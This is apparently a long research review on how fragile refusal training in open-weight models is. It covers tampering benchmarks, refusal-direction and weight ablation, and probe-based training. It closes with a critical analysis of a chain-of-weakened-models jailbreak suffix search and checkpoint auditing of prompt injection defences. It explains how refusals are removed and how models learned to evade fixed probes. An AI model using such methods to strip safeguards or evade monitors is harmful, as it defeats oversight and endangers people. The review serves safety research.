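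The reported strength of these defences has been unreliable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside researchers' tests put the best defences at several hundred. Each defence's developers had chosen their own attacks and measures, so Hossain and colleagues built a common test. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. For each pairing of model and attack, they searched for the version of the attack that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general benchmark by more than 10%. A judge rated how compliant, specific and convincing the responses were on a scale from 0 to 1.

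Every model scored at least 0.74 under its most effective attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90, and two much larger models, tested less thoroughly, scored 0.88 and 0.93. Harmless fine-tuning again did some damage: the undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 afterward, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering.

After tampering, the Qwen3 chat models generally scored lower than their base versions, which might mean that the chat models' training left some resistance. The Llama 3 chat models scored higher than their base versions. They refused about as often but seemed to write better answers when they complied, and the judge's score depends on both compliance and answer quality.

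The most resistant of the five defended models used TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any tampering the model answered only about 18% of the general benchmark's questions correctly, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Che and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with the unlearning version of TAR, the only one of their eight methods that resisted fine-tuning well. The resulting models often had trouble producing fluent text. Resistance therefore means little unless general ability is measured too, since a model that does everything badly is easy to defend.

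Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models. Four defences left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level on two models. Two others reduced the Llama models' general ability to roughly the level of guessing and still failed to prevent most of the harm. TAR reduced harmfulness slightly on one model and not at all on the other two.

Because several of these methods were designed to resist weaker attackers, Hossain and colleagues also tried a milder attack, with less training and only a small share of harmful examples. Careful tuning of the defence helped in some cases against this attack. Booster, which is meant to reduce the effect of harmful updates, lowered the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Against the full-strength attack, both of the tuned defences left scores of 0.82 or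 more. Such methods may therefore be useful against accidental erosion of refusals or a small amount of bad data in a fine-tuning service, but they do not stop someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals.

All of these tests concern refusals. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining text might leave less for an attacker to uncover, but Hossain and colleagues did not test this, and the gpt-oss study offers only indirect evidence. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals of both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without the same reduction. The two then performed about equally well in biology, so halving some of the data evidently made little difference. However, the two models may have differed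 in other ways, and the result does not show what thorough filtering would achieve.

### Can tampering show how far unknown prompts could get?

Fine-tuning an open-weight model is an obvious precaution when testing it. Che and colleagues argue that evaluators should also tamper with closed models, even though ordinary users can only send them prompts. A search for jailbreaks will miss some, so it gives only a lower limit on what prompts can achieve. Changing the weights is a more powerful attack. If it usually succeeds at least as well as the best prompt, its result could serve as a conservative estimate that tends to overstate the danger. Che and colleagues compare this to designing buildings for loads well above those expected in use.

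They tested the idea on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, produced by the eight unlearning methods at different stages of training. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each version and measured how much of the lost biology score each attack recovered. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

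This is good evidence for a tendency, but it does not establish a limit. Someone who can change the weights can also leave them alone and use any prompt, so the best possible attack with access to the weights is at least as strong as the best prompt. However, an evaluator runs only a few attacks on a limited budget, and these may not beat a prompt that nobody has thought of yet. Adding a single new attack raised the number of exceptions from one to five. The 65 versions also all come from one original model, and most are successive checkpoints of the same eight training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 65 independent trials.

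Che and colleagues repeated the experiment for jailbreaks on only nine models, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to show whether models more vulnerable to tampering were also more vulnerable to prompts.

An estimate can also be so conservative that it is useless. In the *TamperBench* experiments, undefended models of similar size all had nearly the same score after tampering, so an evaluator could not have used those scores to tell which model was hardest to jailbreak. In Lermen and colleagues' tests, the original Llama 2 chat models still refused between 35% and 55% of harmful requests with a simple jailbreak, while the fine-tuned 7B and 70B versions refused none. Stronger jailbreaks would narrow that gap, but because fine-tuning can remove nearly all refusals from almost every model, showing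 that it does so for one model gives an evaluator little information about that model in particular.

Tampering can also understate what the original model could do, because it may damage the model's abilities. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the greatest harmfulness without protecting general ability, one Qwen3 model's benchmark accuracy fell from 59% to 18%. A jailbreak might then get a better answer from the original model than a plain request gets from the damaged copy. Fine-tuning is therefore a more convincing test of what a model knows than of how well it resists prompts, and only if the evaluator checks that the model is still competent afterward.

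Gentler tampering may be more informative about a model's vulnerability to prompt attacks. In Che and colleagues' unlearning experiments, the models that regained the most of what they had unlearned after harmless fine-tuning or pruning (deleting some weights) also tended to be the most vulnerable to prompt attacks. Adding tampering results to prompt results improved predictions of how well the most effective prompt attack would work. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83, so the predictions accounted for about 69% of the variation instead of 59%.

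## Removing parts of a model to find where refusal is produced

Researchers use ablation to find which parts of a model produce refusals. They disable one component, such as a group of weights or a pattern in the activations, and test the model again. If the model stops refusing harmful requests but does everything else as well as before, its refusals depended on that component. Fine-tuning is of little use for this because it can change weights anywhere in the network.

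A badly damaged model may fail to refuse simply because it can no longer write a coherent reply. Even if removing a component stops refusals and the model still writes coherently, this doesn't show that the component is the whole of the model's safety. To refuse, a model has to process the request, recognize that it is harmful and produce a refusal, and a break at any of these steps could end refusals. A model that has lost the last step, for example, may still recognize harmful requests. If the model keeps refusing after the removal, the component may still contribute to refusals even though the model can refuse without it.

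### Safety-critical weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat for weights that mattered for refusing but not for ordinary tasks. The 7B model originally averaged 58% on six tests of general ability. After they removed less than 3% of its weights, it complied with nearly all of 100 harmful requests and still averaged more than 50%. When they also attacked the model, for example with adversarial suffixes, removing less than 1% was enough.

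Guessing would average roughly 37.5% on the six tests, because each offers either two or about four possible answers. A fall in the average score from 58% to 50% therefore removes about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Wei and colleagues preserved more of the model's ability by removing ranks, which are simple patterns that add up to a full weight matrix. One such edit raised the attack success rate on plain requests to 71% and left average ability at 58%. In general, they needed to remove fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%.

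These small percentages describe only the part of refusal that can be separated from other abilities. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusing, regardless of what else those weights did, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on ability tests fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. They counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so gibberish would also have counted, and without the ability tests this result would have looked as good as the others.

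Wei and colleagues also found that a component can carry information about harm without having much effect on whether the model refuses. Llama 2 7B Chat has 1,024 attention heads, which are units that move information between tokens. From the activity of more than half of them, a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet removing the most predictive heads was less effective at ending refusals than removing the weights that the team had separated from those needed for ordinary abilities.

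If refusals depend on so few weights, protecting those weights might defend against fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights most important for safety while training the model on ordinary instructions. The table gives the attack success rate afterwards, in per cent.

| Share of all weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
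| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing helped against ten examples but made almost no difference against 50 or more. The starting rates are much higher than those Qi and colleagues found after training Llama on ordinary instructions, perhaps partly because this judge looked only for refusal phrases, but the rates within the table can still be compared. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism, so an attacker doesn't have to alter the weights that produce refusals. Although the weights identified by ablation are necessary for refusal in the original model, protecting them is not enough to preserve it.

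### The refusal direction

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and each layer produces thousands of them. A direction is a fixed weighting of those numbers, which combines them into a single score. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights and found a single direction in each that controlled refusal. Erasing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless ones. The second experiment makes the first more convincing, because general damage to a model would not explain why it began refusing more.

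Suppose a model has only two activations, *a* and *b*, and refuses whenever the score 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* is above 3. Refusal in this model depends on one direction. A second score, 0.8*a* − 0.6*b*, measures a direction at right angles to the first and represents what the request is about.

| Request | *a* | *b* | Refusal score | Topic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Harmless | 5 | −2.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

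The model refuses the first request and answers the second. If its refusal score were always zero, it would answer both. The topic scores would still be 1 and 5.5, so the model would still have information about each request's topic. Refusal here depends on one direction rather than on either activation alone. Setting only *a* to zero would leave the harmful request with a refusal score of 4, and the model would still refuse it.

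Later work has confirmed that a single direction can control refusal, and has found that a model can have many such directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of them in versions of Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. A cone here contains every direction made by adding a few basic directions in any positive proportions. The cones had up to five basic directions, all at right angles to each other, and every direction inside them affected refusal.

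The made-up model shows why this need not mean five separate mechanisms. Raising *a* by 4 for the harmless request gives a refusal score of 3.4, and raising *b* by 4 gives 4.2. Either change makes the model refuse, although the two are at right angles and the model has only one refusal score. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, the work on cones also showed that identifying distinct mechanisms requires checking nonlinear effects as well as the angles between directions.

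*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful content, of incomplete requests and of requests beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction in Gemma 2 9B. The cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of about 53 to 66 degrees), and some pairs were close to right angles. But strengthening any of the directions had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

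Removing the directions revealed differences that strengthening them had hidden. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, were beyond its abilities or treated it as a person. Removing a direction based on a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusals much more broadly. The refusal direction a researcher finds therefore depends partly on which refusals they start with. For harmful requests, the original finding still explains well what can switch refusals off, but it explains less completely how the model produces them. Later researchers have also asked whether the direction predicts which jailbreaks transfer.

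### Why jailbreaks can resemble safe requests

If refusal depends on where a request falls in the model's activations, a jailbreak could work by moving a harmful request to where harmless ones fall. Jain and colleagues tested this mostly on small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with some text, and the combination determined whether it was unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" and harmful with "bomb". This let them control exactly what the models learned at each stage, which is impossible with a commercial chat model.

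Jain and colleagues found that safety training made a small change to the weights that acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones. Safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, and better training methods pushed the clusters further apart. Safety training also stretched the unsafe cluster, so that a single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs, compared with 12% among safe ones. This fits the evidence for a refusal direction, although Jain and colleagues used a different method.

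To check that the weight change caused the clusters, the researchers added it to the original weights in different proportions. The clusters separated further as the proportion increased. Adding more than the full change made the models with the simplest safety training more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved their performance on safe inputs.

Successful jailbreaks produced activations much closer to those of safe inputs, and the weight change had little effect on them. Jain and colleagues measured this by taking an input's distance from the centre of the unsafe cluster and subtracting its distance from the centre of the safe one, so a positive result means the input is closer to the safe cluster. In the made-up model above, the two requests in the table can serve as the centres. If a jailbreak moves the harmful request to *a* = 5 and *b* = −1, it is then 6 units from the harmful centre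 and 1.5 from the harmless one, so the result is 4.5. Its refusal score is 2.2, so the model complies.

Stronger attacks in the artificial setting moved inputs closer to the safe cluster. Against one of the better safety-training methods, the strongest jailbreak succeeded 97% of the time and the weakest 32%. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, and a model that complies with a request will probably have activations resembling those for other requests it answers. They found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but most of the detailed evidence comes from the small models.

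According to *Minionese*, a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, at different positions in the input. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while the model continued to represent the request as harmful, which complicates the idea that a jailbroken model treats a harmful request as safe. This result is compatible with Jain and colleagues' finding if the distance they measured mostly reflects the model's preparation to answer or refuse. A monitor that reads the harmfulness signal might therefore catch a jailbreak that the model fails to refuse.

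### Predicting refusals from part of a model

Ablation tests whether a model can still refuse without a given part. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether part of a model is enough to predict when the whole model will refuse. They hypothesized that safety training builds a kind of classifier into the network. They took the earlier layers of four chat models with fewer than 9 billion weights and added a simple classifier trained to copy the full model's decisions, including its mistakes.

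The best of these partial models achieved an F1 score above 80% with as little as 20% of the layers. F1 combines two kinds of error:

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

TP is the number of refusals that the partial model predicts correctly, FP the number it predicts for requests that the full model complies with, and FN the number it misses. F1 can be high simply because refusals are common. On one set of 1,000 requests, half of them harmless, Llama 2 refused 707. A classifier that predicted refusal every time would score 707 / (707 + 146.5), or about 83%. Reaching 80% is therefore weak evidence for Llama 2, but stronger evidence for the other models, which refused closer to half of the requests.

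A partial version of Gemma needed about 20% of the layers to reach an F1 of 90% on the kind of data used to train its classifier, but about 50% on a different set of requests. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues then collected attacks that had succeeded on the full models and tried them on the partial ones. Transfer didn't stabilize until the partial model contained at least half of the layers. They concluded that smaller partial models did not properly represent the full model's decision, even if they predicted refusals well on ordinary requests.

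Attacks developed on half of Llama 2 also transferred to the full model, getting past its refusals 70% of the time. Attacks developed directly on the full model succeeded 22% of the time and took about twice as long to compute. This transfer is better evidence than accurate prediction that the partial model captures something the full model uses, because a prediction can be accurate while relying on information that has no effect on refusals, as with Wei and colleagues' attention heads. But some of the improvement may come from an easier objective. The attack on the partial model only has to change the predicted decision, while the usual attack tries to make a particular reply more likely. An attack also counted as successful if the model appeared to comply, whether or not its answer contained anything harmful.

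The same findings suggest that developers could defend a model by stopping harmful requests partway through the network, before the model writes anything, or by concentrating adversarial training on the layers that matter most to the decision to refuse. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also suggest training models to spread that decision over more layers, so that this kind of attack would take more computation.

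### Testing a defence on models that don't refuse

Models without refusals can also be useful for testing new safety training, because it is hard to tell how much a new method adds if a model already refuses most harmful requests. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) started with two models that mostly complied. One was a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusal direction had been removed, and the other was an early Mistral 7B model that had never been trained to refuse. Using both guards against the possibility that the method only restores something left over from earlier safety training.

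The researchers trained these models with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. A probe flagged activations associated with harmful answers, and training pushed the model towards activations that the probe classed as harmless. A separate penalty discouraged changes to the model's answers to ordinary requests. The method used no examples of refusals.

When the probes stayed fixed, they stopped detecting harm because the models learned to evade them, and average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Regularly updating the probes during training reduced harmfulness substantially, while the models kept at least 95% of their general ability. The 95% was a condition for choosing which checkpoints to report, so other checkpoints may have lost more ability.

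Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the resulting models' responses in the chosen checkpoints. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as slang for delicious food. Other responses looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and a large share were disrupted text, especially from Mistral. These models were less harmful, but users with legitimate but borderline questions might find a garbled answer more frustrating than a clear refusal.

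The researchers then tried to remove the refusal direction from the trained models. This changed the models' harmfulness by between −0.03 and +0.07, whereas it raised the standard Llama 3 model's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76. The difference is not very surprising, because a model that rarely refuses has few refusals to remove. It shows that the new behaviour doesn't depend on the usual refusal direction, but not whether it depends on another direction that a different edit could remove. Fine-tuning is a separate threat, and it defeated every defence that Hossain and colleagues tested.

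Results against jailbreaks were mixed. On the Llama model, ordinary preference optimisation did better against adversarial suffixes, while the probe method did much better against an attack that supplies the beginning of a harmful answer. None of the attacks was designed to defeat the probe method, and the researchers warn that attacks tailored to similar defences have beaten them before.

New probes could still detect harmful answers after training. Given one harmful and one harmless example, they ranked the harmful one higher 85% to 90% of the time, compared with 88% for Mistral and 89% for Llama before training. Only Llama had ever learned to refuse, so a model can represent the difference between harmful and harmless text without any training to refuse. This is further reason to treat recognising harm and acting on it as separate abilities.

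## A chain of progressively weakened models, 2024 to 2025

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in many small steps, so weakening a model this way also produces a series of intermediate models. Wang and colleagues used such a series to search for adversarial suffixes, in work first released in October 2024 and presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They attacked the weakest model first, used the resulting suffix as the starting point for attacking a slightly stronger one, and continued along this chain to the original model. On the two most resistant models they tested, this search found far more jailbreaks than the same search without the chain. The comparison had several flaws, some of which favoured the chain.

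### Starting from an easier problem

In mathematics, a homotopy is a continuous change from one function into another. It is useful for minimising a function *f* that has many local minima, which are points lower than everything around them but not the lowest overall. A search that only moves downhill stops at the first local minimum it reaches. *Homotopy-based training of NeuralODEs for accurate dynamics discovery* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to choose a function *g* whose minimum is easy to find and blend the two:

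H(x, t) = (1 − t) g(x) + t f(x)

This function equals the easy one when *t* is 0 and the hard one when *t* is 1. A program minimises the easy function, then repeatedly raises *t* a little and searches again from the point where it stopped, until *t* reaches 1. If the steps are small, each new minimum is often close to the last. Engineers still use the method, for instance in *Continuation methods for higher-order topology optimization* (2026), to decide where to place material in a structure.

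An invented example shows how the detour can help. Suppose *x* can be any whole number from 0 to 6. At each step, a search moves to the neighbouring number with the lower value, if that is an improvement.

| *x* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy version | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Halfway version (the average) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Hard version | 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

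On the hard version, a search that starts at 0 moves to 1 and stops there with a value of 3, because both neighbours are higher. It never finds the lowest value, which is 1 at *x* = 5. On the easy version, the search runs from 0 to 3. If it continues from 3 on the halfway version, it moves to 4 and then to 5, which is also the lowest point of the hard version.

Without the halfway version, the search would start on the hard version at *x* = 3, move toward 2 because the value there is lower than at 4, and end at the poor minimum at 1. *Continuation Path Learning for Homotopy Optimization* (2023) lists a suitable schedule of steps as one of two things the method's performance depends on heavily. Even a good schedule does not guarantee success. If the hard version had a value of 0 at *x* = 0, a direct search would have started at the lowest point, while the search through easier versions would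 still have ended at *x* = 5.

### Changing the weights to find the text

For a suffix search, it is not obvious what the easier function should be. Wang and colleagues obtained one by changing the model. They write the loss as F(p, x), where *p* stands for the model's weights and *x* for the input, and a low loss means that the model is likely to begin its response by agreeing to the request. An ordinary suffix search keeps *p* fixed and looks for a better *x*:

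min over x of F(p, x)

Fine-tuning a model to comply instead keeps the input fixed and changes the weights, which is much easier because weights can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Each set of weights along the way defines a different function of *x*, and these functions form the series that a homotopy needs. The most weakened model corresponds to the easy version in the table and the original model to the hard one.

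The method relies on small changes in the weights causing only small changes in the loss for a given input. Suppose a suffix succeeds when its loss is at most 1, and moving to the next stronger model changes the loss of any suffix by at most 0.05. A suffix that has just succeeded then has a loss of at most 1.05 on the next model, so the new search begins close to success. A search on the original model alone begins with a meaningless string, whose loss may be far higher.

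Even when two suffixes are close in loss, the best one for the next model may differ in many tokens, just as the lowest point in the invented example jumps from 3 to 5 between the easy and halfway versions. In principle, neighbouring models differ by a single update to the weights, but Wang and colleagues skipped many of the intermediate models to save time, so the steps in their experiments were larger. Whether the chain works therefore has to be tested by experiment.

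They also had evidence that gradients are poor predictors of how different tokens affect the loss. For 20 requests, they tried every possible token at each of four places in a suffix and ranked the tokens by the resulting loss. They then compared this ranking with the one the gradients predicted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement was between 0.50 and 0.52, while random rankings scored about 0.50. For image classifiers, the score is typically above 0.90.

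Gradients could still be useful, because the test gives little evidence about whether they can pick out a small group of promising tokens, which is how GCG uses them. The measure is designed to give extra weight to the top of a ranking, but if it had done so strongly here, random rankings of 32,000 or more tokens would have scored close to 0. A score of 0.50 would be expected if all ranks counted about equally.

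### Results on four models

Wang and colleagues tested four small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna 7B. They drew 100 harmful requests from each of two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. The judge was a version of Llama 2 13B that HarmBench's developers had trained for that role.

The most informative comparison is between two searches that differ only in whether they use the chain. Both try random replacement tokens and keep the best, without using gradients. The plain search works on the original model throughout, while the other starts from a weakened version. Wang and colleagues also ran GCG and AutoDAN, which gradually modifies human-written role-play prompts. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, after 500 and 1,000 iterations (rounds of trying out changes).

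| Method | Llama 2, 500 | Llama 2, 1,000 | Llama 3, 500 | Llama 3, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 53.5 | 61.5 | 17.0 | 19.5 |
| GCG | 53.5 | 63.5 | 44.5 | 59.0 |
| Plain random search | 28.0 | 37.5 | 33.5 | 47.0 |
| Random search with the chain | 86.5 | 99.5 | 46.0 | 76.5 |

On Llama 2, the random search succeeded on 199 of the 200 requests with the chain and 75 without it. On Llama 3, the chain raised the number from 94 to 153. The tests on Mistral and Vicuna could not show any benefit, because every method succeeded on at least 98% of requests within 500 iterations.

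After 500 iterations on Llama 3, the chain had no real advantage over GCG, having succeeded on 92 of 200 requests to GCG's 89. By 1,000 iterations, the gap had grown to 17.5 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 1,000 such experiments. None of the methods had clearly levelled off on Llama 3, so the rates measure only how many requests each method could solve within the iteration limit, and some of the slower methods might have caught up later.

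The table also qualifies the claim about gradients. GCG did considerably better than random search over the same number of iterations, but each of its iterations takes 85% longer. In the time GCG needs for 500 iterations, random search can complete about 925. Even after 1,000 iterations, random search had a success rate of 37.5% on Llama 2, compared with 53.5% for GCG after 500. On Llama 3, the two were about level. Gradients therefore seem to have been worth the extra time on Llama 2, while on Llama 3 their benefit roughly offset it.

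Gradients made little difference once the chain was in place. Wang and colleagues added the chain to GCG and reached 99.0% on Llama 2 and 77.5% on Llama 3, almost the same as random search with the chain. This supports the idea that a good starting point matters more than a better way of choosing each token.

Adding the chain to AutoDAN had much less effect. Its success rate rose from 61.5% to 68.5% on Llama 2 and fell from 19.5% to 14.5% on Llama 3. The fall is only ten requests, so it could be chance. Wang and colleagues point out that AutoDAN starts from one family of role-play prompts instead of searching among all possible strings, so its attacks are not very diverse. If Llama 3 resists that whole family, a better starting point within it may not help. They conclude that testing a model's robustness requires a diverse set of attacks.

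To check how the chain worked, the researchers took suffixes found on the weakened models and measured their loss on the original, using hard requests on which GCG had failed and the chain had succeeded. The average loss fell fairly steadily as the search moved through stronger models, so progress on the weakened models carried over to the original. But this evidence covers only requests on which the chain had worked, and the same pattern might not appear among the 47 on which it failed for Llama 3.

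They also started the search from less thoroughly weakened models. This succeeded on some of the hard requests, and in those cases the loss fell faster than with GCG. Starting from the weakest version succeeded on all the hard requests, but again only because Wang and colleagues had selected requests on which it succeeded.

The method requires access to the model's weights. Someone with that access who only wanted harmful answers would have little reason to complete the chain, because its first stage already produces a model that complies. The finished suffixes matter when a company runs an open-weight model as a service and users control only the prompt. An attacker could then develop a suffix on a downloaded copy and use it on the service. The results are therefore evidence about how well the original models resist prompts.

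### Problems with the comparison

Wang and colleagues weakened each model using the same 200 requests on which they later tested the attacks. This did not inflate the results the way overlap between training and test data usually does, because the final test was on the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on the answers.

The overlap between the requests used to weaken the models and those used to test the attacks limits what the comparison shows. The chain was prepared on these exact requests, unlike the other methods, and might help less with requests not used in the weakening. Weakening the models with half of the requests and testing the attacks on the other half would settle this. Wang and colleagues did try weakening the models with a separate collection of harmful examples. They found that the versions closest to the original were consistently harder to attack, but gave no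 success rates.

Preparation also takes time, but little per request if there are many. Fine-tuning took about 20 minutes, or six seconds for each of the 200 requests, while an attack of 1,000 iterations took about an hour. For a single request, fine-tuning would add about a third to the attack time.

Wang and colleagues' method of counting iterations is a more serious problem. When an attempt on an intermediate model failed, they generally discarded the suffix and did not count that attempt's iterations, whereas they counted every iteration of the plain search. The chain's figures therefore understate the work involved, and the paper doesn't report by how much.

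If the chain really used twice as many iterations as recorded, its results at 500 in the table would represent 1,000 actual iterations and should be compared with the plain search at 1,000. The chain would still be far ahead on Llama 2 (86.5% to 37.5%), but its lead on Llama 3 would disappear (46.0% to 47.0%).

Doubling the count would weaken the comparison with GCG less, because each GCG iteration takes longer. The chain's results at 1,000 counted iterations would have taken 2,000 actual iterations, which last about as long as 1,080 of GCG's. On Llama 3, GCG would be unlikely to close a 17.5-point gap in 80 more iterations. The true number of uncounted iterations could be smaller or larger than assumed here.

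The paper also gives two success rates for GCG on Llama 2 after 1,000 iterations, 63.5% in the main results and 69.5% in the table that shows the effect of adding the chain to other methods. The difference of 12 requests could come from two separate runs, since GCG is partly random, but the paper does not explain it. With the higher figure, the chain's lead over GCG shrinks from 36 points to 30. The main text and the appendix also differ on how long the fine-tuning lasted and how many intermediate models it produced, which would make the study harder to repeat exactly.

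Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable evaluations can make it impossible to compare attacks fairly. The result for Llama 2 is large enough to hold despite any of the problems above, unless the amount of uncounted work was very large. The result for Llama 3 is less certain. A chain of weakened models probably makes the search easier, but how much may vary a lot between models, and two models are too few to show why.

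The success rates are also unsuitable for ranking models. Wang and colleagues fitted each attack to the model they tested it on, which is appropriate for finding that model's weaknesses. By contrast, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) excludes any model that helped to create its attacks or tune their settings, because such a model could look unfairly vulnerable. This rule is easy to break by accident, and in the first release one version of Qwen 2.5 was both a tuning model and a test subject. Wang and colleagues also did not test their suffixes on other developers' models.

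### Why a hardness proof is not a defence

Wang and colleagues prove that finding the best input is NP-hard in general, starting from a standard computer science problem called 3-SAT. The problem gives a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", in which each letter can be true or false. The task is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. No known method does this efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

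The proof turns any such list into a small neural network. An input of 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, the network calculates A + B + (1 − C) and caps the result at 1. The clause therefore contributes 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 if all of them are false. With *k* clauses contributing s₁ to s_k, the network's output is

f(x) = −(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k)

The output reaches −k only when every clause is true. For example, if A and B are false and C is true, the clause above contributes 0, and the output can't go below −(k − 1). So a method that always finds the lowest output of any network would also solve every 3-SAT problem. The theorem doesn't depend on a language model's design, so a model could contain a network like this.

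No developer would train a chat model to have this structure, which is one reason the theorem has so little bearing on real models. NP-hardness describes how the worst-case work grows across an unlimited family of ever larger problems. Finding a suffix of limited length for one particular model is a single, finite problem. That problem may be enormous, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ strings of ten tokens, but its difficulty depends on how many of those strings work and how well the loss guides a search towards them. For Mistral and Vicuna, even random search succeeded on nearly every request.

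An attacker also needs only a suffix that works, not the best one. A developer therefore cannot cite the theorem as evidence that a model is safe. The chain relies on similar trained models tending to have similar weaknesses, which need not be true of arbitrary networks, so it does not overcome the theorem.

### Attacks that fail on the weaker model

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks that work on a safety-trained model also work on weakened copies of it. For each of the four models, they took 50 successful attacks on the original and tried the same suffixes, unchanged, on its weakened versions.

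Attacks on Vicuna, which has relatively weak safety training, carried over well to its weakened versions, but attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not. The Llama attacks worked better on versions very close to the original than on those further away. The paper charts the results without stating exact rates, but the failures are enough to disprove, for these models, the assumption that any input that jailbreaks the original also jailbreaks the weakened copy.

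The invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose any value of 2 or less counts as success. Then 5 and 6 succeed on the hard version, and 3 and 4 succeed on the easy version. The easy version is easier because a simple search from 0 reaches a solution, but none of the hard version's solutions work on it.

In the appendix experiment, suffixes that jailbroke the original Llama models did not tend to work on the weakened ones when reused unchanged. This is compatible with the chain's success, because the chain revises the suffix for each model. But it means the chain cannot work simply by finding one suffix that jailbreaks every version.

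Wang and colleagues suggest that the overlap between two models' vulnerabilities depends on how far apart the models are and on the original model's safety training, but they leave a rigorous analysis to later work. One plausible reason for the poor transfer is that a suffix search fits a string closely to one set of weights. A string that exploits a quirk of the original model may stop working when fine-tuning changes that quirk, even if the fine-tuning also makes the model more willing to comply.

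Some of the failures may not have been refusals. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models until they could jailbreak the weakest versions without searching for a suffix. A long string of gibberish could confuse a model that would already answer the request, and a confused answer counts as a failure too. The paper does not separate confused answers from refusals, and it reports no test of the weakened models' general ability. Reading a sample of the failed responses would show whether they were refusals or confused answers.

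In either case, a tester who looked for jailbreaks only on a weakened copy could miss some that work on the original. The same caution applies to saved training checkpoints, which other researchers have used to audit defences against prompt injection. Tests on earlier or weaker versions can add to a list of a model's vulnerabilities, but testers still have to try each attack on the model people will use.

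## Training checkpoints as a test of prompt injection defences

A developer who trains a model to resist attacks often already has weaker versions of it, because training programs can save checkpoints along the way. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) used such checkpoints to test defences against prompt injection in *Alignment Under Pressure*. The team, from Imperial College London, first posted the study in May 2025 and later retitled it *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*. Their method starts with the model before it learned the defence and moves through intermediate checkpoints to the model meant for users, without undoing any training. As in functional homotopy, the suffix found on one version becomes the starting point for the next.

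### StruQ and SecAlign

A model reads the user's request and any outside content as one text, so it can mistake an instruction in the content for part of the request. StruQ and SecAlign, the two defences in the study, mark which part is which and train the model to act only on the user's part. StruQ trains it on examples in which the content contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it.

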